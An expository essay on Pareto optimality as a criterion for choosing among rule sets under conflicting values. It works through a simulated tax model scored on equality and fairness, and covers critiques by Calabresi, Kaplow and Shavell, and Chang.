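# Pareto optimality as a criterion for choosing among rules when values conflict

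## What does it mean to judge a set of rules by several values?

Pareto optimality is a criterion for comparing options when success has more than one measure. An option passes if no available alternative does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The criterion is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), and economists mostly apply it to people, asking whether another arrangement would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The measures can also stand for values. For example, one can compare two tax codes by how equal they leave a society and how severely they treat tax evaders. The test is attractive because it doesn't require deciding how much of one value is worth giving up for another. However, many options often pass, and the test rules out none of them when every option trades one value against another.

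Before anyone can apply the test to rules, somebody has to settle what the options are and how well each one serves each value.

### Rules as things to choose

Much of the formal work on this comes from computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, which are communities of interacting programs or people whose rules a designer may have to write from scratch. They call each rule a norm. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) describe an authority that chooses the best subset it can afford from a list of candidate norms, some of them incompatible or redundant. Their example is an airport border, where one candidate lets all passengers cross freely and others require them to register a passport or fill in a form.

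Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, start from norms with blanks in them. A tax norm, for example, might require each wealth group to pay its own rate but leave the rates open. Filling every blank in every norm with a number produces what they call a normative system, or more plainly, a rule set. The menu is the collection of rule sets available for choice, and it is infinite when the blanks can take any value in a range.

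### From a value to a score

Montes and Sierra follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as abstract standards of judgement that hold across situations. A value acquires definite content only through a goal in some context. Equality, for example, can mean an effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores between partners at home, so no single measure of equality fits both.

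The designer next turns the goal into a value measure, a function that rates how far an outcome promotes the value. In this framework, the function takes a state of the whole society and returns a number from -1 (the state strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (the state strongly promotes it). An earlier paper, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), calls such functions proxies for the values they represent.

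A value measure grades states, and a rule set is not a state. It influences which state a society ends up in, usually with some chance involved. Montes and Sierra therefore define the alignment score of a rule set N on a value v as an expected value:

alignment score of N on v = E[ f_v(final state of a run under N) ]

Here f_v is the value measure for v. In practice, the society is simulated many times under N, the last state of each run is graded, and the grades are averaged.

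This definition ignores everything that happens along the way, but other definitions include it. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) averages the change in preference over every step of every path. In its example of a self-driving car, a norm of always driving slowly keeps the car in the state "safe" and scores 0 for safety, because nothing improves or worsens. Driving fast when safe scores about -0.22. A measure that graded only final states and gave "safe" full marks would score the always-slow norm at 1. Since a score of 0 can mean that things stayed perfect, comparing alignment scores from two studies requires checking whether each one measures changes or final states.

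Both methods infer a norm's support for a value from what happens when the norm is in force. Serramia and colleagues instead stipulate that support at the outset, giving each norm a rate between -1 and 1 for each value. Free border crossing gets 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, and the passport and form requirements get the reverse. Montes and Sierra present this as the key difference between the two approaches. They call their own view consequentialist, meaning that a norm supports a value only to the extent that its results do. They describe stipulation as implicitly deontological, since it attaches the support to the norm itself, and they object that the rates are given without further justification.

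The objection is strongest when effects are hard to foresee, as in the tax model below. But simulating outcomes still requires someone to stipulate which statistic represents equality and to make assumptions about how people behave. Directly stipulated scores are also easier to inspect and dispute because they need no model of society. Pareto optimality applies in the same way wherever the scores come from. Free crossing, scored (1, -1), is better than passport registration, scored (-1, 1), on one value and worse on the other.

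### A tax model with two values

Montes and Sierra demonstrate their method on a simulated society of 200 agents who pay into a common fund and receive money from it. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). Ten agents are evaders, who try to skip payment at every step, and the other 190 always pay.

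Four norms govern each step:

- Collection sets the fraction of their wealth that members of each group pay in tax.
- Detection sets the probability of catching an evader, which may not exceed one half, to reflect the difficulty of enforcement.
- Fines set the extra fraction that a caught evader owes on top of the tax, up to everything the evader owns.
- Redistribution sets the share of the fund that goes to each group, after the fund has grown by 5%. Members of a group split its share equally, evaders included.

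That makes twelve numbers, five of which (the redistribution shares) must add up to 1. Any allowed choice of these numbers is a rule set. Montes and Sierra state that this is a toy model, not a guide to real tax policy. The agents do not reason, so heavier fines never deter them.

The two values are equality and fairness. Equality is 1 - 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. G is the average difference in wealth over all pairs of agents, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and close to 1 when one agent owns nearly everything. Fairness is 2p - 1, where p is the share of evaders who end in the poorest group. This is a narrow definition of fairness that leaves out, for instance, taxing people by their ability to pay.

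The baseline rule set collects no taxes, catches no evaders and leaves the initial distribution of wealth unchanged, so its scores are easy to check by hand. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of one third, which gives an equality score of about 0.33. An evader placed at random has a one-in-five chance of being in the poorest group, which gives a fairness score of -0.6 (own arithmetic). Montes and Sierra report 0.34 and -0.59.

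They used computer search to find four other rule sets, each with a different target: equality alone (the equality set), fairness alone (the fairness set), the product of the two measures (the product set), and the lower of the two alignment scores (the maximin set). Each score is an average over 500 runs of ten steps. Because both formulas are linear, the averages can be converted back into plainer quantities, shown in the last two columns. Those figures are this report's own arithmetic from the published scores.

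| Rule set | Equality | Fairness | Average Gini index | Evaders in poorest group, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality set | 0.95 | -0.28 | 0.025 | 3.6 |
| Fairness set | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 9.7 |
| Product set | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.145 | 9.4 |
| Maximin set | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 8.7 |
| Baseline | 0.34 | -0.59 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

The norms behind these scores are as follows, with the groups in order from poorest to richest.

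| Rule set | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality set | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness set | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Product set | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Maximin set | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |
| Baseline | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0% | 0% |

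Under the equality set, everybody pays a broadly similar tax rate, so the rich pay more in absolute terms, and everybody gets back a fairly equal share of the money. Wealth converges to a narrow range. Evaders often do well under these rules. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders finish as the richest agents, though on average between three and four of the ten land in the poorest group. This is probably because agents' wealth is so similar that a lucky evader pulls ahead of the rest and one who has just paid a fine drops behind. Montes and Sierra remark that evaders growing richer than honest taxpayers goes against the ordinary sense of a fair tax code, and that their fairness formula does not explicitly capture this.

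The fairness set, by contrast, taxes the top two groups at around 70%, because undetected evaders accumulate there, and sends the largest share of the fund to the middle group, which consists mostly of law-abiding agents. The poorest group pays almost nothing and receives almost nothing, so both evaders and law-abiding agents who fall into it stay there. Since the group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, at least 30 of its members are law-abiding, and all 40 share 2% of the fund while the 40 in the middle group share 42% (own arithmetic). None of this lowers the fairness score, though Montes and Sierra observe that the fairness set impoverishes many honest agents, most of whom end in the lower half of the wealth range.

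The product set also moves hardly any money into or out of the poorest group. It catches fewer evaders than the other three sets but fines them more heavily than the equality and fairness sets do. The resulting wealth distribution is moderately narrow, with the evaders near the bottom. The maximin set has the heaviest fine, and only the fairness set matches its detection rate. In the plotted run, it splits the society into two clusters, one above a wealth of 50 and one below, with every evader in the lower cluster.

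The maximin set, the most punitive of the four, comes third on fairness. Anyone who assigned support by inspection would probably have got this wrong, by giving frequent detection and heavy fines high marks for fairness. The comparison is not clean, since the tax rates and shares differ as well, but Montes and Sierra also tried to separate the contributions of the norms. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint gain among contributors by averaging what each adds to every possible combination of the others. The fairness set gains 1.52 in fairness over the baseline. Detection accounts for 0.46 of that, redistribution for 0.45, fines for 0.42 and collection for 0.19. Redistribution, which applies to everybody, honest or not, therefore does almost as much to push evaders down as detection does. For the equality set, collection alone accounts for 0.50 of a gain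 of 0.61.

They also found that the effects of the norms in the fairness set are not simply additive. In at least one combination, adding another norm from the set lowers fairness. This is a good reason to score and choose rule sets as wholes rather than rely on judgments of individual norms.

### Dominance and the Pareto set

One rule set dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. All four sets from the searches dominate the baseline, which has no taxes, and they score better than it on both values. The equality set's fairness score of -0.28 is poor, since a negative score means that fewer than half the evaders end at the bottom, but it is still well above the baseline's -0.59.

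None of the four sets dominates another. Ordered from highest to lowest equality, they score 0.95, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.60 on equality and -0.28, 0.74, 0.88 and 0.93 on fairness, so fairness rises each time equality falls. With two values and no ties, no option in a group dominates another exactly when the ranking by one value is the reverse of the ranking by the other.

A rule set is Pareto-optimal if nothing on the menu dominates it. The Pareto set contains all the Pareto-optimal options on the menu. If the menu holds only the five rule sets in the table, the Pareto set contains all of them except the baseline.

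Some writers call this property strong Pareto optimality, to distinguish it from a weaker one. A rule set is weakly Pareto-optimal if nothing on the menu is better on every value. Suppose the menu also held a rule set with an equality of 0.71 and a fairness of 0.80. The product set has the same equality and more fairness, so it would dominate the new set, which would therefore not be Pareto-optimal. The new set would still be weakly Pareto-optimal, because no other set beats it on both values. Every Pareto-optimal option is also weakly Pareto-optimal, and the difference matters only where ties occur. Montes and Sierra claim the weak property for a rule set that truly achieves the maximin target, meaning that no alternative is better on all values at once. They describe this as analogous, but not identical, to Pareto optimality.

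Whether a rule set is Pareto-optimal depends on the alternatives it is compared with. If these include every rule set that the twelve numbers allow, the published results show that none of the four dominates another, but they do not prove that any of the four is Pareto-optimal. Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidate rule sets, recombines the better ones and repeats. This heuristic tends to find good candidates but is not guaranteed to find the best. They also set it to stop once a candidate passed 0.9, so the searches that ended at 0.95 for equality and 0.93 for fairness were not attempts to find the maximum.

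A more serious gap is that each of those two searches ranked candidates by only one value. If some rule set has an equality of 0.95 and a fairness of 0.10, the search for the equality set would not have ranked it above the set in the table, even though it would dominate that set.

Sampling adds some further doubt, because the tables give no margins of error and the product and maximin sets differ in equality by only 0.03. If their true order on equality were the reverse, the product set would dominate the maximin set.

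Better rule sets may exist. Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, adapted the same tax model and used algorithms that look for a whole Pareto set in one search. One of their solutions combines an equality of 0.9999 with the highest fairness they found. They explain that evaders are so few that sending them all to the poorest group hardly changes overall inequality. The formulas support this explanation, because fairness depends only on rank. If ten evaders ended slightly poorer than everyone else, and everyone else were equal, both scores would be close to 1. The two measures do not conflict by definition, so any trade-off between them must come from what the four norms can bring about. But their fairness figures run as high as 7, far outside the range from -1 to 1, and they chose the number of evaders at random in each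 iteration. Their results therefore cannot be added to the table above or establish that anything dominates the four sets.

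## Why can Pareto optimality fail to narrow the choice?

In the tax model, switching from the baseline to another of the five rule sets can improve both equality and fairness. The maximin set, for example, would raise equality by 0.40 and fairness by 1.33 (own arithmetic). If the two measures are accurate and nothing else matters, there is no reason to keep the baseline. This argument for the Pareto test holds however people weigh equality against fairness, provided they want more of both.

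Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, put this argument formally. They study protocols, which tell the members of an organisation such as a fire department how strongly to favour each action in each situation, from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory). Ideally, a function would combine a protocol's scores on all the organisation's values and perfectly represent the organisation's preferences. They consider this function difficult to define and assume only that it is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score on one value raises the total if the other scores stay the same. Any such function ranks a protocol above those it dominates. The organisation can therefore discard the dominated protocols without first working out the right function, and its decision-makers can choose among the rest.

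The test also uses only the order of the options on each measure, so any rescaling that preserves that order leaves the Pareto set unchanged. Bárány, Lee and Shubik make this point about players' payoffs in a game in *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*.

### One lower score is enough to block a ranking

Because Pareto dominance requires so little information, it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Dominance is a partial order. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, but for some pairs neither option dominates the other. Of the ten pairs formed by the five rule sets in the tax model, dominance ranks the four that include the baseline and leaves the other six unranked (own arithmetic). Dominance does not settle whether the options in an unranked pair are incomparable in some deeper sense.

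The size of a difference does not affect whether a rule set is Pareto-optimal. The maximin set is 0.03 ahead of the product set on equality and 0.14 behind it on fairness, and the 0.03 is enough to prevent a ranking. A more extreme case is a hypothetical rule set with an equality of 0.96 and a fairness of -1.00. Compared with the equality set, it would lower the average Gini index by only 0.005, while the number of evaders who end in the poorest group would fall from 3.6 to none (own arithmetic). Most people who cared about both values would call that a terrible trade. The new rule set would still be Pareto-optimal among these sets, because it would have the highest equality score. Rejecting it requires some rate of exchange between equality and fairness, which the Pareto test does not use.

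### A Pareto-optimal option need not be better than a dominated one

Suppose the menu also includes a rule set that scores 0.70 on both values. It is not Pareto-optimal, because the maximin set (0.74 on both) and the product set (0.71 and 0.88) both dominate it. The equality set, which scores 0.95 and -0.28, is Pareto-optimal on the same menu.

Neither the equality set nor the newcomer dominates the other, because the equality set has 0.25 more equality but 0.98 less fairness. With the newcomer, the average Gini index is 0.15 instead of 0.025, and 8.5 of the ten evaders end in the poorest group instead of 3.6 (own arithmetic). Someone could reasonably prefer the newcomer.

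The mistake comes from treating Pareto optimality as a measure of how good an option is. We can judge whether one option is better than another by comparing the two, but Pareto optimality depends on how an option compares with every other available option. *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (Calabresi, 1991) quotes the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who describes the relation with a diagram. In such a diagram, with equality plotted from left to right and fairness from bottom to top, a Pareto-optimal point is an improvement only on the points to its southwest, which are lower on both values. The newcomer lies southwest of the maximin set but northwest of the equality set.

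This matters for arguments about reform, because a Pareto-optimal replacement can be worse than the dominated rules it replaces. A critic of the current rules therefore needs to show that the proposed replacement itself dominates them. If the menu is finite and the current rules are dominated, at least one Pareto-optimal option dominates them. We can find one by moving from the current rules to an option that dominates them, then to an option that dominates that one, and so on. Each step improves at least one score and lowers none, so the steps can't return to an earlier option and must end at one that nothing dominates.

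### The result depends on the menu, the list of values and the measures

If the maximin and product sets were removed from the options, the rule set at (0.70, 0.70) would become Pareto-optimal without any change in its own scores. Removing options can make a remaining rule set Pareto-optimal but never the opposite, and adding options has the reverse effect. Whoever chooses the options can therefore make any rule set Pareto-optimal by leaving out everything that dominates it.

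Even an honestly chosen set of options depends on assumptions about what is possible. In the tax model, three of the four optimised rule sets come close to the limit on the chance of catching an evader. With a higher limit, the search might have found rule sets that dominate some of the four. The limit may therefore affect which rule sets are Pareto-optimal, even though it has nothing to do with what equality or fairness is worth.

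Lengthening the list of values usually weakens the test. Take an option x that is Pareto-optimal on the original list. Add a new value, and suppose that some option y now dominates x. Then:

1. y scores at least as well as x on every original value.
2. y does not score better than x on any original value, since it would then have dominated x before the addition.
3. So y ties with x on every original value and scores better on the new one.

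Adding a value therefore removes an option from the Pareto set only if another option had exactly the same scores on every value already counted. For example, if two rule sets had identical equality and fairness scores and one was cheaper to run, adding cost would eliminate the more expensive one. But exact ties are rare when the scores are averages over hundreds of simulated runs, and without ties, a longer list of values either leaves the Pareto set unchanged or enlarges it.

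The Pareto test eliminates fewer options as designers list more of the values that matter. Suppose the designer adds a third value, that the authority should not take people's property, and measures it by the share of people's wealth that the authority takes. The baseline takes nothing, so it has the highest score of the five rule sets on this value, and none of the other four dominates it any more.

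A badly built measure can also make a bad rule set Pareto-optimal, because an option with the highest score on any measure, with no ties, is always Pareto-optimal, whatever its other scores. The fairness set passes because it has the highest fairness score, which does not count the harm the set does to honest taxpayers. The set's lead over the product set is a quarter of one evader (own arithmetic). A better measure that also counted this harm might erase that lead. The product set would then dominate the fairness set, because it already has more equality.

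Adding an irrelevant measure can also make a poor option Pareto-optimal. If each of the five rule sets received a random number as an extra score, the baseline would have a one-in-five chance (own arithmetic) of getting the highest number, which would make it Pareto-optimal. A long list of loosely relevant indicators gives every poor option many such chances.

Two measures can rank every possible state of a society the same way and still rank rule sets differently, because an alignment score is an average over many runs. Suppose one rule set always produces a Gini index of 0.20, and another produces 0.10 in half of its runs and 0.32 in the other half. Montes and Sierra measure equality as 1 - 2G, where G is the Gini index, so the steady rule set scores 0.60 and the variable one 0.58. Replacing G with its square root would change the scores to about 0.11 and 0.12, reversing the order (own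 arithmetic). Both formulas run from 1 to -1 and rank any two distributions of wealth the same way. Rescaling is sure to preserve the order of rule sets only if it is done after averaging.

### How many options remain

The number of Pareto-optimal options depends mostly on how many measures there are and how they are related. A useful benchmark is a set of random options scored without ties on independent measures, so that an option's rank on one measure doesn't help predict its rank on another.

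Start with two options, A and B. A has a one-in-two chance of beating B on any given measure, so it beats B on all k measures with probability (1/2)^k. B is equally likely to beat A on all of them. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore:

2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1-k)

With two measures, dominance ranks half of all pairs. With five, it ranks one pair in sixteen.

The next step is to find how many of n options are Pareto-optimal on average, which is the subject of Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*. Call this average A(n, k). With one measure, only the best option passes, so A(n, 1) = 1. For more measures, line up the options from best to worst on the last measure and consider the one in place i. Nothing behind it can dominate it, because everything behind it does worse on that measure. Everything ahead of it does better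 on that measure. It is therefore Pareto-optimal if none of the options ahead of it also beats it on all of the remaining k - 1 measures. In other words, it has to be Pareto-optimal among the first i options on those k - 1 measures. On average A(i, k-1) of the first i options are, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability is A(i, k-1)/i. Adding up these probabilities for all n places gives:

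A(n, k) = A(1, k-1)/1 + A(2, k-1)/2 + ... + A(n, k-1)/n

This is the same as the recurrence A(n, k) = A(n-1, k) + A(n, k-1)/n. For two measures, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for 100 options. Putting the results for two measures into the recurrence gives the results for three, and so on. The values in the table are this report's own calculations from these formulas.

| Independent measures | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Average number of Pareto-optimal options out of 100 |
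|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 43.9 |

With ten measures, at least 90 of the 100 options are Pareto optimal on average. The probability that one given option dominates another is 1/1024, and there are 100 × 99 ordered pairs, so the average number of dominated options is at most 9.7 (own arithmetic).

O'Neill (1978), in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, studied the same problem in game theory. In the version published in 1981, players take the place of the measures and bargain over which of several outcomes to choose, with every ranking of the outcomes equally likely for each player. Bárány and colleagues report that O'Neill found the whole distribution of the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes for two players. For n outcomes, its mean is approximately ln n + 0.577 and its variance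 is approximately ln n + 0.577 - π²/6. For 100 outcomes, the mean is 5.2, matching the table, and the standard deviation is about 1.9 (own arithmetic). Most menus of 100 would therefore leave between three and seven options. A single option would remain only if it came first on both measures, which has a 1% chance.

With two independent measures, then, the test removes most options from a large menu. The mean number that pass also grows slowly, so a million random options would leave only about 14 (own arithmetic). But the options that pass need not do well on both measures. An option that comes first on one measure and last on the other always passes, while one that comes tenth on both among 100 random options has a 59% chance of being dominated (own arithmetic). Bárány and colleagues show that, in a large menu of n options, one in place c on one measure and place d on the other is dominated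 with a probability of about 1 - e^(-cd/n). For two tenth places out of 100, this gives 63%.

Real measures are seldom independent. Positive correlation between them generally reduces the number of Pareto-optimal options, and negative correlation increases it. At the extremes, if two measures rank the options in exactly the same order, only one option is Pareto optimal, and if one order is the reverse of the other, every option is.

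The four optimised sets of the tax model are an example of exact reversal. Four random options with independent scores would have had only a one in 24 chance of all passing the Pareto test (own arithmetic). But each set came from a search with its own target, and such searches tend to find options that are each good at something different. Serious proposals probably differ in much the same way, since few people would put forward a plan that is worse than a rival's in every respect. The test can eliminate little when the obviously wasteful options are never proposed.

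The filtering also makes values look more opposed than they are. The correlation between equality and fairness is about -0.95 across the four optimised sets, but adding the baseline changes it to about 0.2 (my own calculation from five points, so only an illustration). The baseline is poor on both values, and moving away from it improved both. When there are two measures and no ties, a Pareto-optimal option that scores higher on one measure than another Pareto-optimal option always scores lower on the other measure. Someone who saw only the four optimised sets might therefore wrongly conclude that any gain in equality must reduce fairness.

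### Calabresi's objection that the test is empty

Calabresi, then dean of Yale Law School, makes the more radical complaint that the Pareto test can never count against the way a society is currently arranged. He uses the economists' version, which compares how well off people are, and he defines this as broadly as possible, so that a person who envies the winners or thinks their gains undeserved is worse off too. If a change would hurt nobody even in this sense, nobody would have a reason to oppose it, and he asks why it would not already have happened. If somebody does oppose it, that person expects to lose something, and the change doesn't qualify.

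People often miss improvements. They may not know that a change would help everyone, may be unable to compensate the losers, or may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Calabresi groups these obstacles together as transaction costs, building on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who insisted that such costs belong in economic analysis. For Calabresi, missing knowledge and the difficulty of making deals limit what is possible, just as missing technology does. A society without a frictionless engine is not failing to use an option it has, because the engine does not exist yet. Overcoming a transaction cost is likewise an innovation that adds a new option. Calabresi concludes that any society is at a Pareto-optimal point or will immediately reach one, and that the criterion is "of no general use as a normative guide".

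Calabresi applies the same reasoning to proposed remedies, such as having a government impose a beneficial change directly when private bargaining is too expensive. He argues that if people knew of an available method that hurt nobody, they would already be using it. If they are not, some people must expect to lose from it, and compensating them must be impractical. He gives the same answer to proposals for making bargaining cheaper, which would already be in place if nobody expected to lose from them.

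Much of the conclusion follows from how Calabresi defines an available change. He counts a change as available only when nothing prevents its adoption, so it is unsurprising that none remain to be adopted. The claim is also difficult to refute, since he treats even a delay between discovering an improvement and adopting it as a transaction cost. He does not deny that discoveries or forced changes sometimes leave everyone better off. He also accepts that it may be worth paying economists to persuade people that a change would benefit all of them, just as it is worth paying inventors. The Pareto test at least describes what those economists should look for.

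The tax model avoids Calabresi's conclusion for a simpler reason, which is that its test counts only two values. Calabresi concedes that a similarly narrow test, counting only financial gains and losses, would not be empty, because people might block a financially harmless change out of envy or on moral grounds. The model's menu is also wider than his, since it includes every rule set that the twelve numbers allow, whether or not everyone would agree to adopt it. The test can therefore reject the baseline even though the richest agents keep all their wealth under it and would have good reason to object to the equality set.

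Calabresi objects that the narrower test gives up neutrality. It ignores some losses, so somebody has to decide which ones count, and he thinks this decision should be made openly. His objection also applies to the tax model. The test rejects the baseline there because Montes and Sierra count equality and fairness but leave out other values, such as any claim people may have to keep what they own. The result is useful to people who accept this choice of values, but it can't persuade those who reject it.

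### Discarding waste and searching for better rules

Once a list of values is accepted, the test works well as a first filter because it spares decision-makers from debating options that nobody who shares those values should want. Some caution is sensible when a rule set is dominated only by a small margin, since errors in the scores could account for the difference. A record of the rejected options is also useful, because the rule set at (0.70, 0.70) would be a candidate again if the maximin and product sets proved unworkable.

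The test also gives the designer a reason to keep searching. When each option is better on one value and worse on another, the designer can look for a rule set that avoids the trade-off instead of choosing which value to favor. The product set partially succeeds, with fairness 0.05 lower than the fairness set's and equality 0.11 higher. Montes and Sierra think this is because it relies more on fines, which only evaders pay.

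A designer could also add a new kind of norm. In the tax model, evaders who have just been caught still receive their share of the common fund. A fifth norm could withhold some or all of that share. Setting the withheld fraction to zero would reproduce every existing rule set, so the designer would lose no options. A new search could show whether any of the added rule sets dominates one of the four.

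## Is dominance across values the same as agreement among people?

The tax model uses measures of equality and fairness, whereas economists apply the Pareto test to the well-being of each person. The mathematical relation is the same in both cases, so a designer who replaces the value measures with one measure of well-being for each person gets the economists' test.

But the reasons for accepting the two tests differ. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* notes that a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off would get unanimous support. Nobody is then owed an explanation for a loss. Values can't support or oppose a change, and they aren't harmed when a rule scores lower on them. The value test only requires people who already accept the list of values to be consistent. But a value measure can represent interests that no vote would capture, such as those of animals or people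 not yet born.

### When everyone prefers the option that the value test rejects

In Section 2, the equality set dominates the baseline, but the richest agents would object to it. The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a society has five people, one of them a tax evader, and each person's well-being depends only on their own wealth. The two values are measured as in the tax model, with the poorest person as the poorest fifth. P, Q and R are three rule sets whose outcomes are certain. All figures are this report's own arithmetic.

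| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader's wealth | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Wealth of the four honest people | 11, 20, 30, 40 | 12, 21, 31, 41 | 12, 21, 31, 60 |
| Equality | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 1 | -1 | -1 |

Everyone is slightly richer under Q than under P, so everyone prefers Q. But the evader is no longer the poorest under Q. Fairness falls from 1 to -1 while equality rises, so the value test does not rank P and Q.

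R also makes everyone richer than P does, but most of the gain goes to the richest person, so equality falls along with fairness. P therefore dominates R on the two values, although all five people would vote for R.

One remedy is to add average wealth to the list of values. R has the highest average, so P would no longer dominate it, but R would not dominate P either. Every change that benefits everyone would pass the value test only if each measure on the list rose whenever everyone gained, and neither equality nor fairness always does.

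### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that this kind of clash is unavoidable if fairness has any weight of its own. They call a method of assessment welfarist if it depends only on how well off each person is. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they consider a function W that assigns a number to each state, meaning a complete description of the world. If W is not welfarist and satisfies a continuity condition, in some cases it ranks one state above another even though every person strictly prefers the second.

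Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, sketch the proof in plain language:

1. Because W does not depend on well-being alone, there must be two states, Fair and Unfair, in which each person is equally well off but W(Fair) is greater than W(Unfair).
2. Create Unfair-II by adding to Unfair a small amount of some good that everybody wants, the same amount for each person.
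3. By continuity, W(Unfair-II) gets as close as we like to W(Unfair) as the added amount shrinks. For a small enough amount, W(Fair) is therefore still greater than W(Unfair-II).
4. Everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Unfair, and hence better off than in Fair. W nevertheless ranks Fair higher.

Their example is corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. Under Unfair, wrongdoers pay fines and social insurance looks after the victims, so everyone is as well off as under corrective justice. Unfair-II costs slightly less to run and leaves each person perhaps a penny better off.

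In the five-person society, the size of the conflict depends on the weight given to fairness. Let W be average wealth plus w times fairness. Fair is the outcome of P. In Unfair, each person has the same wealth as in Fair, but the evader is one of the richer people, so fairness is lower by 2. Unfair-II is Unfair plus an equal bonus for everyone, and Fair scores higher on W than Unfair-II whenever that bonus is less than 2w. With w = 10, Fair scores higher even if the bonus is 19. With w = 0.005, it scores higher only if the bonus is below 0.01 (own arithmetic). The theorem shows that a conflict exists for any positive weight, but not that the conflict is large or common.

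Continuity rules out giving fairness a weight so small that any bonus at all outweighs any amount of unfairness. Kaplow and Shavell consider this a minimal requirement, since even a limit of a trillion to one on the trade between fairness and cost would satisfy it. They also have an argument that doesn't use continuity. Suppose that everyone is in the same position, for example equally likely to injure others in a car accident or to be injured. If fairness favours one liability rule and total well-being is higher under another, each person must be better off under the second, because everyone gains equally. People reach this kind of agreement before they know how a rule will affect them, which raises further questions about unanimity under uncertainty.

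A function that depends only on people's well-being can still conflict with the Pareto principle. In the five-person society, well-being depends only on wealth, and the equality score uses only wealth, yet it ranks P above R. A welfarist function avoids this conflict only if it rises whenever everyone gains. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, with further assumptions about choice under risk, such a function must be a weighted sum of people's well-being.

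### Can fairness give way only when everyone agrees?

The legal scholar Howard Chang accepts the proof but rejects its assumptions. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000), he describes two ways to give fairness a role without opposing a unanimous preference.

The simpler one uses fairness only to break ties in an otherwise welfarist ranking. This violates continuity, because fairness decides between Fair and Unfair but stops mattering once each person has a penny more in one of them. Kaplow and Shavell reply that they would not take such a weak notion of fairness seriously.

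Chang's other proposal gives fairness much more influence. It entitles people to the fairest feasible option but lets them waive this right if everyone prefers something else. In the five-person society, the designer would start from P and move away from it because all five would agree to the move. If one of them would lose from it, the right to the fairest option would stand, however much the others would gain.

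The cost is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Kaplow and Shavell's independence assumption forbids this, and they call the alternative absurd. They imagine a rich man, Bill, in a society where everyone else is close to starvation:

- In regime A, Bill does very well and nobody's rights are violated.
- In regime B, a trivial violation of his rights costs Bill one cent, and everyone else is much better off.
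- In regime C, nobody's rights are violated and Bill is much poorer than in A. The others are better off than in A, but everyone, including Bill, is worse off than in B.

On their reading of Chang, A beats B because of Bill's right, B beats C because everyone prefers it, and C beats A because it produces more welfare. The right choice is A if only A and B are available, but B if C is available too. Chang answers that the example assumes an unreasonable theory of fairness, since a reasonable one would take the starvation into account when identifying the fairest option. That deals with Bill's veto, but Chang still has to defend rankings that change with which options are available. He argues that what people would agree to waive depends on what they could otherwise insist on. Whether an option is Pareto optimal also depends on which others are available, but whether one option dominates another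 never does, so Chang's proposal gives up the fixed pairwise comparisons that the Pareto test keeps.

A related difficulty has arisen in tax economics. Saez and Stantcheva proposed welfare weights that can reflect broader ethical ideas than the standard utilitarian ones, and showed that any tax policy locally optimal under their method is also locally Pareto-optimal. But *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) argues that these weights do not compare policies consistently.

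Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a narrower criticism in a comment with the same title as the 2001 article. They accept the theorem for one society, in which each person has a fixed utility function (a numerical measure of how well off the person is in each state). But social choice theorists usually take welfarism to require also that the same ranking of utilities apply whatever utility functions people have. One society might maximise total well-being while another favours its worst-off members because of a past injustice. Each would decide by well-being alone, but they would use different rules because of the injustice. Ruling this out takes further assumptions, including transitivity (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z) and independence.

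Kaplow and Shavell (2004) reply that they agree but consider the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they criticise, such as making the punishment fit the crime, apply to decisions within a single society and already use information other than well-being there. This seems right for the tax model, where a fairness measure that depends on who evaded tax is not welfarist in either sense. But the comment shows that the theorem alone cannot exclude every use of moral information unrelated to well-being.

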